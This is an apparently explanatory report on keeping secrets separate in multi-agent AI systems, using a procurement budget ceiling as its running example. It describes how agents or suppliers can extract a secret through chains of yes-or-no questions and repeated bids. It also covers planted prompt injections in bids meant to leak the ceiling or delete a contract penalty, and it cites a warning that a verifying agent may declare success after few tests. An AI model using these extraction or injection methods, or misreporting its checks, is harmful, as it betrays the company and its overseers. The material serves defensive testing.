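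For the purchase, fixed rules can release the three status values and the four certificate fields, since a designer can list every permitted value in advance. Free-text letters go to a manager, who sees the labels and sources, and the data's owner also takes part when a letter draws on the ceiling or the advice. A model can read each letter first and mark passages for the manager that resemble a rival's bid. A release that is harmless on its own may still add to what a supplier can work out from earlier ones, so the record has to show the approver what that supplier has already received.

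## Limiting what can be inferred from several permitted answers

A record of what a supplier has received is useful only if someone works out what the supplier can conclude from all of it together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, uses "inference" for cases where an outsider can deduce something hidden from a single response, and "composition" for cases where the deduction takes two or more responses. Checking messages one at a time can catch inference but misses composition, because each message is harmless by itself.

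### Finding the budget ceiling with yes-or-no questions

Suppose procurement may ask finance only whether a given price is affordable. It knows that the ceiling is between 400,000 and 600,000 euros in steps of 1,000, which leaves 201 possible values. If procurement always asks about the middle of the remaining range, each answer rules out about half of them:

| Price asked about | Answer | Ceilings still possible | Number left |
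|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 to 600,000 | 101 |
| 550,000 | No | 500,000 to 549,000 | 50 |
| 525,000 | No | 500,000 to 524,000 | 25 |
| 512,000 | No | 500,000 to 511,000 | 12 |
| 506,000 | No | 500,000 to 505,000 | 6 |
| 503,000 | No | 500,000 to 502,000 | 3 |
| 501,000 | No | 500,000 | 1 |

This search takes seven questions, and any ceiling in the range can be found in at most eight, because eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^8 = 256$ cases. Finance sends only a single word each time, so a filter that looks for the figure would let every answer through. A label rule that permits yes-or-no answers would do the same.

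Now suppose procurement may ask only about the three submitted bids. It hears yes for 455,000, yes for 480,000 and no for 510,000, so the ceiling is between 480,000 and 509,000. That leaves 30 values. If all 201 were equally likely at the start, the answers have revealed

$$\log_2 \frac{201}{30} \approx 2.7 \text{ bits}$$

of the 7.7 needed to identify the ceiling. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a similar measure, mutual information, for leakage along a chain of agents. Mutual information is an average over all possible secrets, and for these three questions it comes to 1.8 bits. The actual answers revealed more because the ceiling happened to fall in a fairly narrow gap between two bids.

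Asking only about the preferred price of 480,000 is safer still. The answer leaves 121 possible values and reveals 0.7 bits. But bits don't measure what the information is worth. If the "yes" reached the supplier bidding 455,000, the supplier would learn that it could charge 25,000 euros more.

### What a supplier could learn by bidding

If procurement can ask only about submitted bids, suppliers choose the prices it asks about. The risk then depends mostly on whether a supplier can change its bid after learning the result of its last one. If all bids are final before finance answers, $k$ bids divide the range into at most $k+1$ parts. Eight evenly spaced bids would still leave about 22 possible ceilings, whereas eight successive bids, each chosen after seeing the last result, would find the exact figure.

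Suppliers don't see finance's answers, but letters from the company can reveal them. Suppose procurement tells a supplier bidding 510,000 that its price is over budget and invites a new bid. The supplier can lower its price by 1,000 at a time until, on its tenth revision, it reaches 500,000 and procurement no longer says it is over budget. A supplier that can bid through affiliated companies, or offer several options at different prices, can test more prices without revising a bid.

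The company can accept one sealed bid from each supplier and allow at most one revision, with the same deadline for everyone. It can also send every losing bidder the same letter, whether or not its price was over budget. But it can't hide the award, so a supplier that wins at 480,000 knows the ceiling was at least that high, and may remember this when the licence comes up for renewal.

### Secrets spread across several agents

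Finance could notice a series of questions about the ceiling because it receives all of them, but it can't see what other agents reveal. Suppose the legal agent tells procurement that the contract needs only one signature, and company rules require two when the budget exceeds 500,000 euros. Together with finance's three answers, this cuts the number of possible ceilings from 30 to 21, although the legal agent has never seen the budget.

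Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, called this compositional privacy leakage. In their definition, a secret $s^*$ is a function of the attacker's state,

$$s^* = g(S^A),$$

where $S^A$ combines what the attacker knew beforehand with its questions and the answers. Leakage occurs when the attacker reconstructs $s^*$ although no agent revealed it. For example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third knows about insurance claims. The attacker learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that he is worried about his heart.

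The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one that people might legitimately want. The questioner was always Qwen3-32B, and it was given a correct plan for combining the answers so that poor planning wouldn't hide a leak. Three models served in turn as the defending agents. In the table, "blocked" is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed completely, and "harmless" is the share of harmless scenarios in which it succeeded.

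| Defence | Qwen3-32B: blocked | Harmless | Gemini 2.5 Pro: blocked | Harmless | GPT-5: blocked | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% | 34.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Plus a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% | 76.4% | 33.7% | 67.3% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Plus the list and past questions | 29.8% | 64.4% | 39.1% | 73.9% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Estimating what the asker knows | 88.8% | 57.1% | 96.6% | 52.9% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
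| One agent voting several times | 97.1% | 57.4% | 92.7% | 61.0% | 81.1% | 65.6% |
| Several agents voting together | 86.5% | 70.2% | 89.9% | 69.7% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B failed to block 68.9% of attacks and succeeded on 68.9% of harmless requests. Gemini's two figures also match each other. These models apparently didn't distinguish attacks from ordinary requests, and the attacks counted as blocked may have failed for the same reasons harmless requests sometimes do.

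Estimating what the asker already knows worked much better, but it also made agents refuse more harmless requests. Patil and colleagues prefer a defence in which agents share their histories of questions and answers and vote, and a single vote is enough to block. This defence let agents complete more harmless tasks on all three models, though its average over the two measures was slightly below that of the best alternative on Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. No defence both blocked the attack and completed the harmless task in more than 61.8% of matched pairs of scenarios.

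The tests favour the defenders in two ways. The attacker followed a set plan, so it had little room to adapt after a refusal. The better defences also all started with a list of sensitive combinations. In the purchase, somebody would have to realise in advance that the number of signatures is a clue to the budget.

Having the agents vote on each answer would also weaken the separation between them. If finance shared its history with legal and procurement, both would learn that 480,000 was affordable and 510,000 wasn't. And if one vote can block an answer, a hijacked agent can stop the purchase. A program outside the agents could keep the history and make the decision instead.

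### Outsiders who see only the questions

An attacker can sometimes infer private information from agents' web searches, without seeing any of their answers. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 1,001 tasks, most of which combined private company documents with web searches. A second model saw only the searches and tried to work out what the documents contained. In one example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's growth in online traffic in 2020, then for something else with a value of 15%. Anyone who sees all three searches can guess that the traffic grew by 15%.

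| Research agent (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | Tasks that leaked | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.0% | 48.7% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 51.8% | 59.3% |
| Trained to solve tasks without leaking | 6.5% | 58.1% |

A privacy instruction reduced the original model's leak rate only to 25.5%, and the drop came mostly from the agent searching less. The model trained not to leak searched more often than the original but named the company in 16.8% of its searches, down from 42.9%. The leak rates also depend on which model checks for leaks. On 100 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 measured a leak rate of 14.3% for the trained model, while the model used for most of the measurements found 7.3%. If procurement can search the web, its searches could similarly reveal its preferred supplier to a search provider.

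### Question limits and a shared history

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of questions. Three freely chosen questions would still narrow the ceiling to about 25 possible values, so the company also has to limit which prices procurement can ask about. The limit has to cover everyone who might pool their answers. If procurement and the orchestrator could each ask four questions, they could combine the answers to find the ceiling, much as two purchasing agents in Zhou and Zhang's example can together exceed a shared allowance. If the budget stays the same for the next purchase, the count must carry over.

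A shared record of disclosures makes such limits possible. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) built one into GAAP, a system for personal assistants described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. GAAP records each item of private data an agent discloses, the recipient, the time and the contents of the tool call. Suppose an assistant gives an airline a passport number to check in for a flight. When the user later asks the assistant to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP uses the record to determine that the confirmation may contain the passport number, and asks the user before disclosing it to the friend.

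In tests with seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose data without permission. It also saves each of the user's decisions as a pair of a data item and a recipient, which cut the number of requests to the user from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. But GAAP wouldn't stop procurement from finding the ceiling, because once a manager had permanently allowed procurement to receive answers based on the ceiling, that permission would cover the eighth question as well as the first. The record contains the information needed to enforce a limit, but the company would have to add a rule that calculates what the answers reveal together.

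The history is itself sensitive, because anyone who reads the answers about affordability can narrow down the ceiling. Stanley and colleagues also note that the record can grow without limit, and it contains only disclosures made through GAAP. If a manager mentions the budget to a supplier by phone, the record won't include it. The company could store just the range each recipient can already infer for the ceiling, such as 480,000 to 509,000 for procurement, and let only the reference monitor read it.

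### When a refusal gives the answer away

A limit based on what the asker could infer can fail because a refusal can itself reveal the answer. Suppose finance refuses any question whose true answer would leave fewer than 20 possible ceilings. After the three bids, 30 are left. Procurement then asks whether 500,000 is within the ceiling. A "no" would leave 20 values, from 480,000 to 499,000, so finance could give that answer. A "yes" would leave only ten, from 500,000 to 509,000, so finance refuses. If procurement knows the rule, it can infer from the refusal that the answer is "yes".

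Database researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Refusing to answer a question can itself reveal sensitive data (*Query Auditing*, UT Austin lecture slides). To prevent this, *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes that the program deciding whether to refuse may use the new question and the earlier questions and answers, but not the secret data. The asker could therefore have predicted the refusal, and learns nothing from it.

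For the purchase, finance would refuse a question if either answer could leave fewer than 20 possible values. The three bids pass this test, because every possible set of answers leaves at least 25. Any later question about a price inside the remaining range would split the 30 values into two groups, at least one with 15 or fewer, so finance would refuse it. The drawback is that finance also refuses questions whose true answers would have been safe to give.

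A finance agent that decides when to refuse can't offer this guarantee, because the ceiling is in its context window and may influence its decision. Ordinary software should decide instead, so the questions must be in a form that software can analyse. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, for example, covers sums, maximums, minimums and similar calculations. Free-text questions are much harder to check this way.

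When GAAP blocks a tool call, the agent's plan continues with an error message that carries the same privacy restrictions as the blocked data, so the agent can't reveal the refusal to an outsider who isn't allowed to receive that data.

### Why noise and rounding don't suit a budget ceiling

Databases that publish statistics often add random noise to their answers. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that someone who repeats a question often enough can average the noise away. Storing the first answer and reusing it helps only if the database recognises the same question when it is worded differently, which can be impossible when the query language is rich enough.

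Suppose finance gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. Procurement could ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If finance stored its answer to "Is 480,000 affordable?" and reused it whenever the question was repeated, procurement could get a new answer by asking whether 480,000 would exceed the budget. Finance would also answer one in ten legitimate questions wrongly, and the company might reject a good bid or overspend as a result.

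Rounding limits what repeated questions can reveal, because the rounded figure never changes. If finance rounded the ceiling down to a multiple of 50,000, procurement could never narrow it further than 500,000 to 549,000. But a supplier would only need to know that a bid of 500,000 passes, and rounding doesn't hide that. The company could also lose a good bid, because finance would round a ceiling of 499,000 down to 450,000 and reject the bid of 480,000, even though the company could afford it. Noise and rounding work better for statistics about many people than for a decision that depends on one exact figure.

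### Long dialogues and persistent memory

An agent with persistent memory can combine facts without being asked to. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling, although no session stated that the user was attending it.

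They wrote 288 invented cases like this and tested six memory systems with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The agents stated the full sensitive connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when they could see every earlier session. They had been told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. The researchers then tried five remedies on two of the systems:

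| Remedy | A-Mem: cases disclosed | Tasks completed | MemGPT: cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal details | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
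| Filtering the final answer | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Removing the links helped even when the service, place and date all stayed visible, so checking only for sensitive values would miss much of the risk. The filter appears to work best, but it used a second model that had information about what each task permitted. Its higher completion rate came mainly from tasks that specifically required agents to leave out personal details.

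Leaks also accumulate when an agent uses the same memory for many tasks. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with an average of 147 personal details each, and measured the share of details that a model ever revealed in a task where it shouldn't have. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the model did each task five times. The share can only rise, because a detail counts as leaked after a single mistake, but this is a sensible way to count because a recipient doesn't forget what it has learned. Better training can slow the increase. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model reached about 26% after 48 tasks on the same benchmark, but stayed below 5% after it was trained to judge which disclosures suit which situation.

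*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that violations increased as agents accumulated memories, even without an attacker. Shuffling the order of events did not stop the increase, so the content of the memory seems to matter more than its order. A simple monitor could predict most violations from what the agent had retrieved, before the agent wrote anything.

Longer conversations leak more with some models but not with others. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) compared one-turn and six-turn dialogues between two agents. In one turn, Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed about 1.6% of the details it should have withheld, and in six turns it revealed 4.9%, while the rate for Qwen3-8B hardly changed. In the six-turn dialogues, most models leaked fastest in the first one or two turns, so stopping conversations early would probably prevent only some of the leaks.

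The procurement agent doesn't need to remember finance's answers after the contract is signed, so the company can clear the agent's memory then. The monitor's record of what each supplier has learned has to last longer, because the same suppliers may bid again next year.

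## Testing whether the separation holds

The company has to test whether its accounts, grants, fixed fields, labels and question limits work together before real suppliers send bids. One successful purchase is weak evidence that they do, because an agent might hold access that it didn't use, or might have told another agent a secret that never reached a supplier.

The tester first needs a definition of correct behaviour that doesn't depend on the system under test. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each task explicit grants and separately written rules for checking the effects the system records. The rules shouldn't prescribe one plan, since an agent can often complete a task in several permitted ways. For the purchase, the access matrix and the grants supply most of these rules.

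### The procedure, in order

A script uses each agent's credentials to attempt everything the matrix forbids, without involving a model. This takes minutes for the purchase matrix, which has 24 cells marked "no", and it finds excess access that ordinary runs never use. Tool servers are a likely weak point. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 reachable servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% offered their tools without authentication.

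A tester can plant marked records and check whether they leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues used unique marker strings, realistic fakes such as card numbers with valid check digits, and plain statements of fact. The company could put a made-up code beside the ceiling, a fake account number in the bank details, and an invented opinion about the penalty clause in the legal advice. Each store needs its own markers so that the tester can tell where a leak began. All the secrets are invented, so a leak during the test does no harm.

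**The tester should run ordinary purchases and inspect every channel.** AgentLeak lists seven: final outputs, messages between agents, the arguments agents send to tools, the results tools return, shared memory, logs, and saved files. The tester should also read the exact text that enters each context window.

A search for known secrets can't detect influence, such as procurement asking for a two per cent discount because it has seen the ceiling. The tester can check for this by repeating the purchase and changing only the ceiling. The preferred price of 480,000 euros is below both a ceiling of 500,000 and one of 520,000, so procurement should receive identical text in both runs. Comparing that text works better than comparing procurement's letters, because a model may word its letter differently each time even when its input is the same.

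If the tester can see only the letters, the company can toss a coin to choose the ceiling before each of 100 runs and have someone who doesn't know the result guess it from the letter. A person guessing at random would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time. This tests for noninterference, which means that a change in protected data has no effect on what an observer can see. Zhou and Zhang note that Garby, Gordon and Sands have machine-checked proofs of this kind, but for a formal model of agents. The company's test covers its real system, but only for the values it tries.

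The tester plants untrusted instructions wherever outsiders' text can end up, including bids, file names, saved memories and messages from other agents. The instructions should try to send data out by several routes, because Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt to steal data by email in OMNI-LEAK's main tests but then failed when the route was a public table.

If the model ignores the hidden text, the run doesn't test the reference monitor, because the monitor had nothing to block. A script should then make the forbidden call instead. For the same reason, Zhou and Zhang count blocked attempts, completed violations and wrongly refused work separately. The tester can also repeat the attacks with an approver who accepts every request, to see which defences depend on a person paying attention.

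The tester **cancels a task** at several points, including while an action is queued and after the bank has accepted a payment.

Tests should pair every attack with a legitimate task. Otherwise, a system that refuses everything would pass. The legitimate task should resemble the attack as closely as possible, so that the system can't pass by refusing anything unusual.

| Test | Paired legitimate task | Pass criteria |
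|---|---|---|
| Attempt all 24 forbidden combinations with the agents' own credentials | Attempt everything the matrix permits | Services refuse every forbidden call and accept every permitted one |
| Look for marked secrets in every channel during ordinary purchases | Complete those purchases | No agent or log reader receives data it has no permission for, in any wording, and every purchase finishes |
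| Raise the ceiling from 500,000 to 520,000 euros | Lower it to 470,000 | Raising it changes nothing that procurement receives, and lowering it changes finance's answer to "no" |
| Ask finance about ten other prices | Ask about the preferred price | Finance answers only about 480,000 |
| Hide a request for the ceiling in the 510,000-euro bid | Put a question about the deadline in the same place | The ceiling stays with finance, and procurement records the right price and answers the question |
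| Hide an instruction to delete the late-delivery penalty in the winning bid | Include a real mismatch between delivery dates | The penalty stays in the draft, and legal reports "not ready" |
| Submit a letter that describes a rival's price in words | Submit a letter about the supplier's own price | The check stops the rival's price and releases the supplier's own |
| Cancel the purchase while the contract check is in the queue | Leave another purchase running | Legal does no more work on the cancelled purchase, and the other one finishes |
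| Break the connection just after finance submits a payment, then cancel | Submit a payment normally | No second payment goes out, and the shared record lists the money as possibly spent |

### Finding leaks in other words

Several of these criteria depend on recognising a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 pieces of recorded text:

| Method | Leaks found | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
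|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers plus known formats, such as card numbers | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Pattern matching found so little because most leaks were paraphrases, such as a message that a balance "exceeds $50,000" instead of the figure itself.

The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% for the combined method and 6.2% for the judge alone. These figures seem inconsistent, because if the combined method flags whatever any of its parts flags, it can't raise fewer false alarms than the judge. Elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% for the judge too, so the 6.2% may be a mistake. The main result doesn't depend on this discrepancy. A human expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94.

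The judge's threshold is adjustable. On a smaller set of 200 texts, the loosest setting missed 2.8% of leaks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless texts, while the strictest missed 21.3% of leaks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless texts. A loose setting suits an acceptance test, where people can read everything the judge flags.

These rates come from English texts about patients, accounts and employees, so they may not apply to a budget ceiling or a legal opinion. To measure its own detector's accuracy, the company can write, say, 100 paraphrased leaks of its invented secrets and 100 similar but harmless messages, run the detector on them, and count the mistakes.

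### What zero failures proves

Suppose an attack fails in all $n$ runs of a test. If its true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good once $n$ reaches about 30.

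| Runs without a failure | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To judge whether such a rate is acceptable, the company has to multiply it by the number of purchases. Suppose it makes 10,000 purchases a year. If 3,000 ordinary test runs showed no over-disclosure, up to 10 purchases a year could leak something. After only 300 clean runs, the limit would be about 100. Lowering it to one a year would take about 30,000 clean runs. For injections, the rate applies only to purchases that contain hostile text. If 200 of the 10,000 do, a rate of 0.1% means 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years. These are all upper limits, and the real numbers may be much lower.

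The limits are higher if the test misses some leaks. If the tester searched only for planted markers and so found 8% of leaks, 3,000 clean runs would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1.2%, or 125 leaking purchases a year. With the combined method, the limit would be about 11 leaking purchases a year.

When a script makes the forbidden calls, one attempt per combination is enough until somebody changes the configuration, because ordinary access-control software should return the same result for the same request each time.

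Repeating a few attacks many times also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood 3,000 runs in OMNI-LEAK's main tests, but those runs reused ten basic attacks. If we count attacks instead of runs, the failure of all ten is still consistent with up to about 26% of similar attacks working. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the ten are not a random sample of everything an attacker might write.

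The formula assumes that attacks after launch will resemble those in the test, but real attackers adapt. A supplier whose hidden text fails can rewrite it for the next bid, and one that finds a version that works will keep using it. The success rate could then jump from nearly zero to nearly one without any change in the company's system. A better test gives skilled testers the design, lets them see each refusal, and allows them to adapt their attacks for an agreed number of days. The test report should include how many attempts they made and how close they came to succeeding. The result still depends on those testers' skill, so it does not establish a success rate for all future attackers.

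### Logs as evidence and as a leak

To trace a leak through three agents, an investigator needs their messages in the order they were sent. But a record that combines all the messages gives anyone who can read it the shared context that the company separated the agents to avoid.

Logs can contain secrets that an agent never sent to anyone. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found sensitive data in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tool calls in 74% of scenarios and in its logs in 85%. The figure for logs was higher because they included the model's written reasoning. Organisations also often leave access keys and tokens unprotected in logs, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency. Someone with permission only to read the log could then use a token to act as the finance agent.

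The company can keep each agent's messages in a separate log that only the people responsible for that data may open. A central index lists each message's purchase number, time, sender, recipient, labels and monitor's decision, plus a short code computed from its text. This is usually enough to follow a message's path and check later that nobody has altered it.

An ordinary hash is a poor choice for that code. If a message has a fixed format and contains the ceiling, anyone with the index can compute the hash for all 201 possible ceilings and see which one matches. An HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use, prevents this as long as readers of the index don't have the key. The index, like the monitor's history of answers about the budget, also needs restricted access.

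Joining the full logs should require approval from the owner of each kind of data. That approval should cover one purchase and expire when the investigation ends. A model that analyses the joined logs is another agent that reads both secrets and suppliers' text, so the only thing it should be able to send out is an alert with fixed fields. El Yagoubi and colleagues protected their own evidence in similar ways. They gave the judge only a masked identifier and the piece of text it had to assess, stored its verdicts without the sensitive values, and kept the recordings in encrypted storage.

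The reference monitor should write the record of actions, since a hijacked agent could leave out its own actions. Including a hash of the previous entry in each new one makes later changes to the log easier to detect, provided the company also keeps a copy of the latest hash where the log's administrators can't change it.

The company also has to decide how long to keep each kind of record. It might keep full messages until the contract is signed and the time for disputes has passed. It can keep the index longer, along with the record of what each supplier has learned. The GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep personal data, such as the names in the bids, in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Deletion has to include backups and any copies a monitoring provider holds.

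### Monitoring after launch

An acceptance test covers only the version of the system it was run on. The script of forbidden calls takes little enough effort to run after every change to an account, grant or tool. The tests with ordinary purchases and attacks need to be repeated when the model, prompt or framework version changes, because such a change can alter the messages agents send one another even when their permissions stay the same.

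Flags are less reliable when leaks are rare. Suppose the agents send 10,000 messages a month and 100 of them leak something. At AgentLeak's rates, the combined method would flag 93 of those 100 and about 475 harmless messages, so only about one flag in six would be correct. In the validation test, where roughly half of the texts contained leaks, about 95% of flags were correct.

Other alarms give fewer false positives. The company can put a fake bank record, which no legitimate task needs, in finance's store and investigate whenever an agent opens it. A sudden rise in refused calls also deserves attention, particularly if it starts just after a new bid arrives. Reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged messages to estimate how much the detector misses.

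Someone must also be ready to revoke grants, preserve the logs and tell affected suppliers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that in October NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A rehearsal with an invented leak would show whether the company can find the source without opening every log to everyone.

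### How this compares with current guidance

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts, and had not replaced it by early December 2026. The first entry is agent goal hijack, which the release post illustrates with hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into tools for stealing data. Other entries cover the abuse of identity and privilege, poisoned memory, and insecure communication between agents.

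OWASP's list of ten agentic risks can help testers find attacks missing from a test plan, but it doesn't set pass criteria for a particular system. It also has no dedicated entry for over-disclosure without an attacker, although OWASP's separate list for language-model applications includes the disclosure of sensitive information. A company that tested only the ten agentic risks could miss a finance agent that discloses the ceiling without being asked.

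*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, released in May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) with partners from five countries, is more relevant to the purchase. The law firm Reed Smith notes that it focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own permissions and memory. According to a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, until evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. On that view, organisations should not relax the access matrix just because a test finds no problems.

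NIST's project on agent identity has mostly produced questions so far. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can keep tamper-proof logs, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to limit the damage after an injection. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. The tests for the purchase address this only in part, through the limit on questions about the ceiling. The NIST project covers agents inside an organisation and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. If a supplier sent its own agent to negotiate with procurement, the company would have to design the tests for that agent itself.

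The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, but the project's planned practice guide is not out yet. The August post on credentials advises giving each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials, and warns against asking people for too many approvals. The acceptance test should therefore count the approval requests per purchase. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October, and NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September.

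NIST plans more detailed security controls for multi-agent systems in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, but the only draft material it had released by October 2026 was an outline for predictive AI. The project's title changed that month because a presidential order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". A search for the newest version should therefore also include "SI agents".

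## Weighing the security gain against lost information and added cost

The tests for the purchase mostly check whether information reaches the wrong agent. Separation can also keep information from an agent that needs it, and that agent can't easily ask for a fact it doesn't know exists.

### Paying before the insurance certificate arrives

Suppose the preferred supplier's insurance certificate is late. The company's current software licence runs out on 31 March, so a manager decides to sign anyway, and the lawyers add a clause that no payment is due until the certificate arrives. The legal agent checks the wording and writes "contract ready" in the status record. The orchestrator reads that the bids are complete, the price fits and the contract is ready, so it asks the finance agent to prepare the payment. The finance agent, which can't read the contract, prepares a payment of 480,000 euros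 to the registered account, and a manager who sees only the amount and the account releases it.

The company has paid a supplier that may be uninsured, and has lost its best means of getting the certificate. No agent exceeded its permissions. The legal agent knew about the condition but not that finance was preparing a payment, and finance didn't know about the condition. The legal agent used "ready" to mean that the wording was finished, but the orchestrator took it to mean that nothing prevented payment.

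Another yes-or-no field, "payment allowed", which the legal agent writes and finance reads, would prevent this. The field starts at "no", and the program that holds the payment token will not pay until it changes. When the certificate arrives, procurement sends a reference to the legal agent, which checks the certificate and changes the field. The manager who releases the payment should also see the certificate, because a supplier wrote it and could have hidden instructions in it.

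The field shows finance whether something still blocks the payment, but not what. If it goes in the status record, procurement and the orchestrator see it too. That does no harm here, since the supplier has signed the clause, but it could if the lawyers were holding the payment over suspected fraud and procurement mentioned the hold in a letter. Sending the field only to finance avoids this risk, but then the orchestrator can't tell why the payment is late. Either way, the head of legal has to approve the release.

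The new field fixes only this failure. The finance agent's context might also show that half the budget becomes available in July, and the legal agent would need that information before accepting a payment date. A designer has to check each pair of agents for information held by either one that could make the other's action wrong.

### How conditions and details disappear

A free-text summary might have preserved the condition, but not reliably. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether binding restrictions survive when one agent hands work to another. In 120 runs, a summary left an open approval to a later agent. The restriction was no longer treated as binding in 34.2% of these runs, and a forbidden action followed in 30.8%.

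A writer can also omit a fact because its importance isn't clear yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes much of the loss to this, because notes record conclusions and leave out observations the writer hasn't connected to anything. Like the UT Austin slides, it recommends keeping the original record, and it says more elaborate instructions to the writer are no substitute. In a separated system, however, each agent can return only to its own files. The legal agent can reread its documents before each report, but the procurement agent isn't allowed to see them.

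Passing on less history can sometimes improve results. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied coding tasks in which one model took over from another partway through. Dropping the earlier transcript raised the pass rate when a more capable model took over and lowered it when a weaker one did.

Agents may also rely on checks that nobody made. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that a verifying agent may run one or two tests and declare success. In the purchase, finance could take "contract ready" as proof that the legal agent had checked the payment terms, while the legal agent expected finance to check them before paying. The opposite failure is a deadlock, in which agents wait for one another indefinitely. With the new field, finance waits for the legal agent, and the legal agent waits for a certificate that procurement may never have requested. AWS advises setting a time limit on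 these waits, after which the system reassigns the task or alerts a person.

### Scheduling meetings without showing the calendar

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents coordinate when each holds private data. Five agents each manage one person's calendar of 16 slots. They must schedule five meetings one after another, each with three participants, and may move existing appointments for a penalty. In half of the 90 tasks, the penalty is higher for some appointments than for others. Every task has a solution, and an optimiser that sees all the calendars finds the one with the lowest penalty.

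For privacy, the researchers estimated how far each agent's beliefs about another's calendar moved from complete uncertainty. If $b_k$ is the believed probability that slot $k$ is occupied, the leakage is

$$\sum_k |b_k - 0.5|.$$

For language models, they asked each agent how its beliefs had changed and counted only movement towards the truth. These are the results for the tasks with varied costs:

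| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost per game | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 15.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 12.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 8.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 7.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 4.60 |

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little but caused by far the most avoidable cost. It reported its availability as often as the other models, but mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the others. Its teammates therefore couldn't tell which appointments were expensive to move. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the lowest avoidable cost, so what an agent withholds seems to matter more than how much. (The models played in mixed teams, so each score also depends on the teammates.)

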